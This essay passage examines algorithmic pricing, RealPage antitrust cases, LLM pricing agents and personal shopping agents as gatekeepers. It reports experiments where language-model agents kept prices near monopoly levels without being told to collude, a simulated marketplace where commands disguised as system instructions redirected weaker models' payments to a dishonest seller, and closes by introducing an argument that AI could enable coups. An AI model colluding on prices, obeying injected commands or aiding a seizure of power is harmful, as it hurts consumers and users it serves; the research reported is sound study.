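Landlords could reject these recommendations, but former RealPage employees told reporters in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, a figure RealPage disputes. The Justice Department alleges that RealPage promoted an "auto accept" setting and had pricing advisers monitor whether landlords complied. According to ProPublica's *DOJ Backs Tenants*, renters allege that the software also recorded which employees had asked to deviate from a recommendation, and that some property managers' pay depended on compliance. A high acceptance rate wouldn't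 prove coordination by itself, since landlords would also accept good advice. With auto-accept switched on, the software came close to being an agent, because it could change a rent without anyone reviewing the change.

### How much rents rose

The most detailed estimate comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). Calder-Wang and Kim searched press releases, archived industry surveys and social media profiles to learn which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. They then compared those companies' buildings with others of similar quality in the same city from 2005 to 2019.

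The software's effect depended on the economy. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents than the others and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. Landlords who wanted to keep rents high together would not have led the way in cutting them, so RealPage has good evidence that its software helps match rents to demand.

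Calder-Wang and Kim also looked for coordination in neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same program. Users there charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas better information alone should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Because rising costs could also produce this pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments, then tested whether the rents better matched landlords each maximising their own profit or together maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better for users of YieldStar and, separately, for users of LRO. They found no significant coordination between the two groups, or among all the customers together after RealPage bought LRO.

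The difference between the two kinds of pricing was $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across the roughly 4.2 million apartments priced with the software, renters would have paid about $1.26 billion more a year ($25 × 12 × 4.2 million), less than the $1.5 billion Calder-Wang and Kim report. Few tenants would notice or sue over an extra $25 on a rent of $1,500, or 1.7%, so it is a good candidate for what Chan and colleagues call systemic harm.

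The White House Council of Economic Advisers made its own estimate of the cost of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), leaving out any gains in efficiency. It calculated that nearly one in four multifamily rentals used a RealPage algorithm. Its method, explained in the *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), uses elasticities, which measure how much demand falls when rent rises. A single building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.8% of its demand because renters can go next door, but if every building does the same, demand falls by only about 1.9%. The council assumed that the elasticity falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as more landlords in an area use the software.

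If a quarter of apartments use the software, the elasticity is about 4.1. By the textbook formula for a profit-maximising seller, the change from 4.8 to 4.1 would raise rents by about 5%. The UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works* gives a similar figure of about 4% of rent, or more than $800 a year per apartment, and $3.8 billion nationally in 2023. But this method calculates the cost of coordination by assuming that landlords who share software coordinate, without testing whether they do.

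Lawyers for renters estimate overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the city. The top of that range is far above any average that Calder-Wang and Kim found.

Some economists doubt that the evidence shows coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that shared information can change rents even when nobody colludes. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings are almost full can safely charge more, whatever the neighbours plan to do. An article from PYMNTS gives a reason why coordination may have little effect on rents. Nearly full buildings have little room for renters driven away by a neighbour's price rise, so a landlord in such a market already has little to fear from rivals and gains little from coordinating with them.

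### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told reporters at the time that the suit did not allege that customers had colluded with one another, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *RealPage faces new antitrust claims from DOJ*. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the case and alleged collusion of this kind, which landlords could have carried out without any software. It said that property managers had called competitors to share information about rents and occupancy, and that landlords had discussed pricing strategies in user groups that RealPage hosted. When an executive at the landlord Willow Bridge asked Greystar, a competitor, for its standard auto-accept settings, Greystar supplied them.

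In a filing about the landlord Pinnacle, the Justice Department argues that landlords who use RealPage's YieldStar or AIRM software have each agreed with RealPage, their common vendor, to align their pricing, even if they never speak to one another. It says they supply private data, know that RealPage will use it to advise their competitors, and understand the likely effect.

The federal court in Tennessee that is handling the renters' lawsuits was cautious about a similar argument. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing between competitors as automatically illegal. They judge most other arrangements by the "rule of reason", which requires plaintiffs to show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court chose the rule of reason because the landlords had joined the alleged conspiracy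 at different times, had not communicated directly and had kept some control over their prices, and because nothing enforced the arrangement.

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it calculates current rents. It may train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

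A judge approved the settlement in 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for competition, had questioned whether the settlement was strict enough. The institute asked how much landlord-entered data RealPage could still use in live pricing, and why the government thought this acceptable.

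The settlement left other cases open. North Carolina is still suing RealPage. Nine states have settled with Greystar and another landlord, LivCor, for about $7 million each, according to FOX 9's *Property management company, LivCor, to pay $7M to settle illegal rent-fixing lawsuit*. The Justice Department filed proposed settlements with Willow Bridge in July 2026 and with Pinnacle in September. In the renters' class action, 41 landlords agreed to pay $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing, and the Tennessee court gave final approval on 15 October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports. The renters' claims against RealPage continue.

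Some states and cities have restricted rent-setting software without waiting for the courts. The governors of California and New York signed laws against it in October 2025, and Philadelphia and Seattle are among the cities that have banned it, according to The Independent's *New limits for a rent algorithm*. Minneapolis has also passed a ban. New York's law concerns residential rents. California's covers pricing algorithms in any industry if two or more firms use them and they draw on competitors' data. A firm breaks the California law only if it uses the algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coerces others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

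### Why undercutting may not pay

A ban on sharing data or software does not affect firms that share neither. Economists have long known that these firms can still keep prices high if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 per period when they compete and 15 when both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 in that period. The other then retaliates, and both earn 10 from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A firm that keeps its price high forever earns 15/(1 − δ) in today's terms, and a firm that undercuts earns 18 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

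15/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 15 ≥ 18 − 8δ, so δ must be at least (18 − 15)/(18 − 10) = 0.375. Undercutting gains a firm 3 now but costs it 5 in every later period, so a firm that cares enough about the future won't undercut.

Agents that react within minutes make the condition easier to meet, because they shorten the time in which undercutting pays. Suppose the profits are in thousands of dollars a day. A firm that undercuts a rival gains an extra $90,000 if the rival takes thirty days to respond, but only about $21 if the rival's agent responds in ten minutes.

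Faster reactions also raise the discount factor. Suppose a product has a 40% chance of still being on sale in a year, and the firms selling it value next year's profit at 90% of this year's. If they could change prices only once a year, the discount factor would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, just too low for high prices to last. If they can change prices every ten minutes, a year has 52,560 periods, each with a discount factor of about 0.99998 (0.36^(1/52,560)).

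The calculation assumes that firms can see each other's prices, and it shows only that high prices can last once firms have reached them. Competing forever is also rational for each firm if the others do the same. More competitors make high prices harder to sustain. If five firms split the same total profits, each earns 6 with high prices and 4 under competition. If a firm can still make 18 by undercutting, high prices can last only if the discount factor is at least (18 − 6)/(18 − 4), or about 0.86.

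### Two prompts, two prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested experimentally whether language models keep prices high. They put two pricing agents, both running on GPT-4, in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the previous 100 periods, read the plans it had written for itself in the period before, and set a new price. The agents could communicate only through prices. Nobody told them how demand worked or that their competitor was a computer.

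Both sets of instructions told the agents to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second said they could try risky or aggressive prices, and reminded them that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

A unit cost 1 to produce. Two ordinary competitors would have charged 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. With the second prompt, the agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. With the first, they charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopolist would have, and made nearly as much profit as the monopolist. Agents with the first prompt answered yes every time the researchers asked whether charging less than a competitor sells more, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the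 difference.

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it set the price again. The agent charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopolist's markup.

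The agents also retaliated against price cuts, but mildly. If a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and an agent with the second by about 0.2 cents. This is much weaker than the full retaliation in the calculation above, so the agents may have kept prices high more because they priced cautiously than because undercutting was unprofitable. If so, a more aggressive competitor could take advantage of them. When the researchers paired the two prompts, the agent with the more aggressive one earned more than its rival. That would give sellers a reason to change their prompts, which should lower prices, though two agents with the aggressive prompt still charged more than ordinary competitors.

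### Newer models and more sellers

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and a more capable model, GPT-5.2, and prices were still above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72.

The result was weaker when Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The average price with the second prompt was below the competitive level. The prompt's wording still had a large effect, but whether it raised prices to a high level or only made them less low depended on the model.

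In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when firms differ or there are more of them. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" ones to consider only the near future. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
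| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and an older kind of learning algorithm | 2–8% |

Collusion broke down with five sellers or with quite different algorithms. A larger and a smaller language model still colluded, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Algorithmic monoculture could therefore make high prices more likely, and buying a cheaper version of a competitor's model would not prevent them.

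The two studies seem to disagree about whether impatience lowers prices. Keppo and colleagues found that pairs of myopic agents charged roughly the competitive price. Fish and colleagues told agents, in a version of their second prompt, to prefer earlier profits to later ones, and prices did not fall. This instruction was much milder than making the agents myopic, and the agents that received it wrote about price wars more often. It may have drawn their attention to the future even though it was meant to make them value it less.

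These markets are much simpler than real ones. Products and costs hardly change, customers don't bargain, and no competitor enters unless the researchers add one. Agents that buy for consumers might also switch to the cheapest seller more quickly than human shoppers do. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have only recently begun to set prices with language models, so there is little public data on the results. Delta already uses generative AI to set some fares, but this does not show that it charges more than it would without AI.

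The closest field evidence concerns older software. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that algorithms learn not to undercut one another. Better demand forecasts explain the result less well, because they should help a station whatever its neighbours use.

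### A law that looks for an agreement

The case against RealPage rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol stations on the same corner may watch each other's signs and match every price rise without breaking this law, if they haven't agreed to do so. Courts have good reason to tolerate this. They could not realistically order a station to ignore its competitor's prices, and a judge who banned high prices would have to decide what every product should cost.

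The government could bring a case against RealPage's customers because they had signed contracts with the same vendor and supplied it with data. McQuade (2025) argues that current law does not adequately reach even that scheme. Firms with independent agents may have no contract, message or meeting for investigators to find, and their owners may not know what strategy the agents have learned. Fish and colleagues point out that an honest shopkeeper might ask a chatbot whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not, but agents running on GPT-4 kept prices high in their experiments.

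Regulating the prompts would be difficult, because the wording that raised prices most was a harmless-looking reminder to protect profits. A warning against collusion may help. It worked for Keppo and colleagues, but in Garra's experiment it reduced high prices without eliminating them. Garra brought prices close to the competitive level by deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to the overcharge. A third seller that set prices at random brought them lower still. But a government could collect such damages only if the law made firms liable for high prices even when they hadn't agreed to fix them. It would also need to know the competitive price, which the researchers could calculate because they had designed the market.

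Keppo and colleagues suggest looking at the conditions that make coordination easy. Competition authorities could restrict data sharing, encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, and check whether a merger would leave the remaining firms with the same pricing objectives. None of these measures requires proof of what an agent intended.

Investigators could rerun a company's agent from any point in its history, change what its competitor charged and see whether the agent retaliated, which they can't do with human suspects. They would need the prompts, the agent's notes and the exact model version, and a company with no duty to keep these may have deleted them before anyone asks.

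## Personal agents as the way into the market

Customers, like sellers, can hand their side of a sale to software. A personal agent has access to a person's accounts and buys, books and writes on their behalf. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists six such products now on sale to consumers, including Meta's Muse and Microsoft's Copilot. Early users have used agents to book tennis courts, compare health insurance plans and register with new doctors.

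Colville works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. His colleague Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that the firms behind these agents could become gatekeepers, companies that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. He and Colville presented the argument in November 2026 alongside the institute's report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms he fears are only beginning to emerge.

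### How a helper could become a gatekeeper

Von Thun thinks that language models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so a company can't rely on its model to keep its customers. An agent is harder to leave because it has learned what its user likes and works through the user's bank, calendar, email and social media accounts. If switching to a rival agent took ten hours of reconnecting accounts and correcting mistakes, and the user valued an hour at $20, the rival would have to be worth over $200 more to the user to justify the switch.

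This lock-in depends on how companies design their agents. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes an open-source agent that stores its memories of the user and the user's preferences on the user's own device. A program called the Gateway manages the connections to email and other services, and passes the relevant details to whichever language model the user has chosen. The user can switch models with a one-line command, and the new model has access to the same information as the old one. Nearly every major Chinese technology company has launched a similar product. But the leading American firms are trying to handle more of their users' lives within their own services, and most people will probably use the agent already on their phone.

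The next step is to bundle agents with products people already use. Google offers its Gemini agent with Search and Android, Meta offers Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft offers Copilot with Office. According to Suarez and Berger's *Agentic AI*, the US Justice Department cited internal documents in its case over Google's search monopoly as evidence that Google planned to make Gemini the "primary agent" in its Chrome browser. Bundling also has an innocent explanation, since an agent is more useful when it can read the user's calendar. Even if a company puts its agent on a billion phones, many of their owners may not trust it with their bank accounts.

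Von Thun expects that once enough people use an agent, its owner will charge sellers unreasonable commissions, impose unfair terms on them and collect their commercial data. He writes of monopoly or oligopoly, but commissions could be high even with several competing agents. Suppose five agents each serve a fifth of a city's visitors, and each visitor uses only one. A hotel charges $100 for a room that costs it $60 to provide. If an agent demands a $39 commission, the hotel still earns $1 from each guest the agent sends, and it has no other way to reach those guests. Each agent can therefore take nearly all the hotel's profit on its own users.

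The example assumes that the hotel has empty rooms and charges every guest the same price. If the hotel can add the commission to the bill, the agent's users will see that their agent is expensive and have a reason to leave it. Competition between agents might return some of the commission to users, for instance by keeping the agents free, but it would do little for the hotel.

The company that owns an agent could also steer users towards its own products or those of its partners. FitzGerald points out that Google was fined €2.4 billion for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results. Users would find steering by an agent harder to notice, because an agent often presents one recommendation, while a search engine shows a page of alternatives.

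The owner could exclude some sellers altogether. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* describes how AI companies are building directories of the outside services that their assistants can use. OpenAI's directory lists approved apps from companies such as Spotify and Booking.com, and in some countries users can pay without leaving ChatGPT. People who shop through the assistant may never see a seller who isn't in the directory.

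Excluding sellers hurts the agent's owner, because an agent that can't use a popular shop is less useful. Large sellers know this, and several have blocked agents themselves. According to The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*, Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, and Yelp admits only those in its paid data licensing programme. JP Morgan Chase's chief executive has said the bank will block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts.

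### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Perplexity secretly entered private accounts, ignored repeated requests to stop and created security risks, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. It also claimed that the companies had agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity had then resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

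Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to stop people from using Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Both explanations could be true. A shop has good reason to want to know who is using its customers' accounts, and one that sells advertising also loses money when software browses in place of people.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's agent, Comet, had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and temporarily barred it from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. To win, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping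 bot* explains that the claim probably fails on the first point, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's servers.

The judges also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use a site on their users' behalf, but it concerns only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court.

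The reasoning fits a customer who tells Comet to buy a particular brand of printer ink. It fits less well if an agent detects that the ink is low, picks a shop and orders a cartridge while its owner is asleep. The more a user leaves to the agent, the harder it is to say that the user is the one entering the shop. Courts may have to revisit the question as agents improve.

Judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had relied on to block Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but they did not order any shop to admit agents. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Companies can also still try to keep agents out by technical means, and The Journal reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse.

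When Amazon's lawsuit was new, FitzGerald (2026) described it in *The Corner Newsletter* as an attempt to control which agents can shop online and how. If Amazon eventually wins, large platforms will be able to decide which agents their customers may use on their sites. Amazon could then admit only its own agent, or those whose owners accept its terms. Shoppers would lose the comparison with other shops that makes an independent agent worth having.

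If Perplexity wins, a start-up will be able to offer shoppers an agent without Amazon's permission, but so will Meta and Google, which already have far more users. A small retailer that depended on their agents for customers could not threaten to block them, and Amazon's power over its sellers could pass to whichever company owns the most popular agent. A Perplexity win would therefore make online retail less concentrated but might concentrate power among the companies that own agents.

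Private deals may matter more than the lawsuit. Meta has arranged for its assistant to shop with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. The Journal compares the likely result to streaming television, where each studio moved its films to its own service and viewers ended up with five subscriptions. An agent that can shop only with its company's partners can't search the whole internet for the best offer, and its user may never learn which shops it left out.

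### The first offer wins

How much an agent's owner could gain from steering depends partly on how agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied such choices at Microsoft, using a simulated market where agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers wanted a Mexican meal or building work, and 300 businesses competed for their orders. A customer might ask for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one.

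The researchers valued an order that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items, and considered any other order worthless. A customer who wanted live music with a meal that cost $20 on average would gain $22 ($40 − $18) from a suitable meal at $18, but lose $18 if the restaurant had no live music.

When the software showed each agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Even then, agents using the leading commercial models did better than a shopper who bought the right dishes at the lowest price without knowing about the seating or music. Agents can ask questions with little effort, and the answers gave them information that wasn't on the menu.

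When the agents' search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they were shown.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business answered first. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 in the building market it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models.

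The test of list position used three identical businesses. If the offers in the test of speed were also identical, accepting the first one cost the customer nothing. But an agent that accepts an offer before the others arrive can't compare it with them, so its user would overpay whenever a slower business had a better price.

If the fastest answer wins, whoever controls the channel would also gain power. A company that runs a marketplace for agents could charge sellers for a faster connection, or deliver its partners' offers a second early. Neither practice would show up in the agent's instructions or its recommendation. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and releasing them together, but its owner would have to be willing to do so.

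Bansal and colleagues warn that their market was static, since no agent or business learned from earlier sales. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

### What happens when many shoppers have the same agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied agents that shop on a website built for people. They gave every model the same sequence of steps (open a browser, visit the shop, type a query, read the listings and check out) so that they could measure its choices. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Allouah and colleagues found systematic biases in what agents bought. It cites another study in which the choices depended on the model.

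A bias that would be harmless in one shopper can determine which products sell when millions of shoppers share it. Suppose ten equally good kettles each have 10% of sales, and 40% of shoppers then start using an agent that always picks kettle A. If the other shoppers keep choosing evenly, kettle A's share rises to 46% (40% from the agent's users and 6% from everyone else), and each other kettle's share falls to 6%. If an update makes the agent prefer kettle B instead, kettle A's share falls from 46% to 6% overnight, although neither kettle has changed.

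Human shoppers also concentrate on bestsellers and the first page of search results, but they don't all change their minds on the same day, and a manufacturer can usually find out why they left. With agents, the manufacturer may have to guess which products a new model will choose, and would have good reason to pay the model's developer for advice.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Shoppers with different agents may also get different deals. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers' release strategies and market incentives could affect who holds this kind of power. The Microsoft experiment provides some evidence that the choice of agent matters. Businesses in the experiment could put false awards, invented reviews or commands disguised as system instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open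 models were much easier to fool, and the disguised commands often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

In the study of delegates that argued over a budget, people whose agents ran on the most persuasive model also got more of what they wanted. Neither study had a strong agent haggle with a weak one over a price, so neither shows how large the gap would be in an ordinary sale.

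Even a small gap in skill between agents could matter, because firms bargain more often than their customers. Suppose a dealer would accept $8,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000. Evenly matched agents might settle on $9,000. If the dealer's agent is better and wins 60% of the $2,000 difference, the price is $9,200. The buyer loses $200, perhaps once in ten years, and won't pay much to avoid it. A dealer who sells 500 cars a year gains $100,000 and can afford a very good agent.

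A personal agent can narrow this gap by spreading the cost of expert bargaining over millions of users. A company with ten million users could pay for a negotiator who knows what every dealer in the country accepted last month, which no single buyer could afford. The users would then depend on a company large enough to be a gatekeeper.

### Money back for inattentive customers

Agents could also shift power towards consumers. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* argues that many firms profit when inattentive customers forget to cancel subscriptions, leave reward points unused, keep expensive mortgages or pay medical bills they could have negotiated. An agent working in the background can handle all of these. A New York Times reviewer found that Muse could fill in tedious forms, get refunds and buy items at half their retail price.

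These savings would go mostly to people who now lack the time or confidence to pursue them. A lawyer can already write a threatening letter about a wrong bill, but a cleaner with two jobs may just pay it. For the cleaner, even an agent that took a commission could be much better than having no help.

Firms would respond, so the savings may not last. They might block agents, charge them more than human shoppers or show them fewer options. They might also raise prices for everyone. Suppose a video service has 100 subscribers paying $10 a month, and 30 of them never watch it. If agents cancel those 30 subscriptions, the service loses $300 of its $1,000 monthly revenue and would have to charge the remaining subscribers about $14.29 each to recover it, assuming none of them left. Those subscribers would pay more because people who forgot to cancel had been subsidizing them. The new price would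 be fairer, but the agents would have saved consumers as a whole much less than $300.

Agents could also make it easier to change suppliers, including the supplier of the agent itself. Much of the information an agent has about its user comes from emails, receipts and calendar entries that a new agent could also read. The new agent could go through them overnight and ask the user a few questions in the morning. Switching might then take the user one hour of work instead of ten, which would reduce the old agent's advantage. But the email provider, the bank and the shops would have to give the new agent access, and some of them sell their own agents.

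*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. Platform agents belong to the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or to firms trying to replace them. Users control agent advocates. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to increase surveillance and lock-in, and they think advocates could protect people's choices. The argument against companies profiting from customers' inattention supports advocates in particular, because a company that earned commission from a gym would have little reason to let its agent cancel a user's membership.

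### Open models and closed channels

Anyone who wants to build an agent advocate needs a capable model, and getting one is probably the easier part. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other people can run the models without needing the developer's permission. The best of these open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, but tasks such as booking a hotel don't require the best model.

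There is good evidence of competition among models. Etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites research by the economist Mert Demirer and others, who found that the number of commercial models is growing fast, that the price of using them is falling steeply and that no model is best at everything. It also cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a company that built strong models without the resources of the largest American companies. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also says new entrants are attracting investment, though it accepts that agents could create new gateways.

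In the Microsoft experiment, a small open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20b, served restaurant customers better than the closed GPT-4o. But the open models did notably worse when they had to do the searching themselves, and GPT-OSS-20b was among those most easily fooled by false awards and reviews. So if open models are only slightly behind closed ones, the gap matters little when an agent orders a taxi, but it matters more when the other side is trying to deceive the agent or has a better model.

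Open weights help much less with distribution. A developer can download a model for free but still lacks WhatsApp's users and a place on the home screen of every Android phone. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) describes a draft report by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators. The draft finds that competition to develop models remains active, but a few large companies hold the infrastructure and the channels to users. Default settings and privileged integration strengthen their position.

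Of the three steps in von Thun's argument, bundling has the most evidence behind it. Lock-in is plausible, but OpenClaw shows that it is avoidable. The abuses he expects in the last step have precedents in search and online retail, but there is little evidence so far of abuses involving agents.

### Rules for platforms and agents

Von Thun recommends that governments stop large firms from favouring their own agents, make services work with rival agents, ban invasive surveillance and require agents to act in their users' interests. The European Union has gone furthest on the first two. Its Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.

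Bostoen and Krämer assessed the law in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), a report for the research centre CERRE. They distinguish two dangers: the owner of an operating system may shut out rival agents, or a powerful agent may itself become a gatekeeper and steer demand. They found the law surprisingly well suited to agents in the near term. Meta, Qualcomm and several regulators supported the project, though CERRE says the conclusions are the researchers' own.

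In January 2026 the European Commission began two proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to specify what Google must do. One would open Android's AI features to rival services, and the other would make Google share search data with competitors. The Open Markets Institute argues that without such orders, Gemini would be the only assistant with operating-system access for the 60% of Europeans who use Android. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) replies that the Commission's regulation is making AI less secure. The worry is reasonable, because an assistant with that level of access can read private messages and move money, and each company that gains access is another one that criminals can attack. But it is a better argument for strict security checks on every assistant, including Google's, than for leaving Google as the only choice.

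Opening Android deals with the first of the two dangers, but it would do less about a rival agent so popular that shops could not refuse its terms. In the Open Markets Institute's response to the Commission's review of the law, Von Thun complained that Europe was "insisting on business as usual" instead of adapting the rules to AI.

The United States has only a draft law, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner published for discussion on 29 June 2026. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) calls it the first proposed federal law to deal with the power of agents. Platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to provide an interface through which a customer's chosen agent could shop, select content or change account settings. The customer would have to authorise the agent expressly and limit what it could do, and could dismiss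 it. If the draft became law, Amazon would have to admit a customer's agent on fair terms, which the Ninth Circuit did not require.

Goodman compares the idea to a 1996 law that let Americans keep their phone number when they switched phone companies. A phone number is easy to move because every network uses it in the same way, but an agent's knowledge of its user is harder to transfer. A list of past purchases can go into a file, but what the agent has learned from hundreds of small corrections may exist in a form that only its developer can use. A rule letting users store their preferences on their own devices, as OpenClaw's users do, would probably achieve more than a right to download a file after deciding to leave.

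Interoperability can also help the companies it is meant to restrain. BEREC expects shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol to make entry and switching easier. But the same standards could strengthen whoever owns the assistant that the public uses, since that assistant can also work with every shop that adopts them. For example, if Amazon must open an interface to a start-up's agent, Meta's agent can use it too.

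Another way to address this problem is to impose a duty of loyalty. Under Warner's draft, agents would owe their users fiduciary duties, the legal obligations a trustee owes to a beneficiary. If a customer chose to shop with Amazon's Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served the customer. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard would accept a weaker alternative, which is that users must at least understand when an agent is working for a corporation. Disclosure is easier to enforce, but people routinely click past notices, and knowing that an agent is biased doesn't tell them which hotel it should have picked.

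Von Thun points out that users can't tell whose interests an agent is serving. Regulators could find out by adapting the Microsoft test to offer an agent two identical hotels, only one of which pays commission to the agent's owner, and varying which offer arrives first. A loyal agent should pick each hotel about half the time. It would pick the paying hotel at least 70 times out of 100 by chance in only about one in 25,000 such tests. The test would have to run without the developer recognising it, which is one reason to use ordinary customer accounts.

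Even a perfectly enforced duty of loyalty to shoppers would not protect the maker of kettle A. If 40% of shoppers had loyal agents running on one model, those agents could all choose the same kettle. The model's developer could then ruin a manufacturer with an update that harmed no shopper.

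## Seizing power with AI in place of officials and soldiers

A company whose AI agents choose what a country buys can ruin a manufacturer, but seizing a state takes police, clerks and soldiers to arrest opponents, close newspapers and cancel elections, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems did this work instead, a small group or even one person could seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

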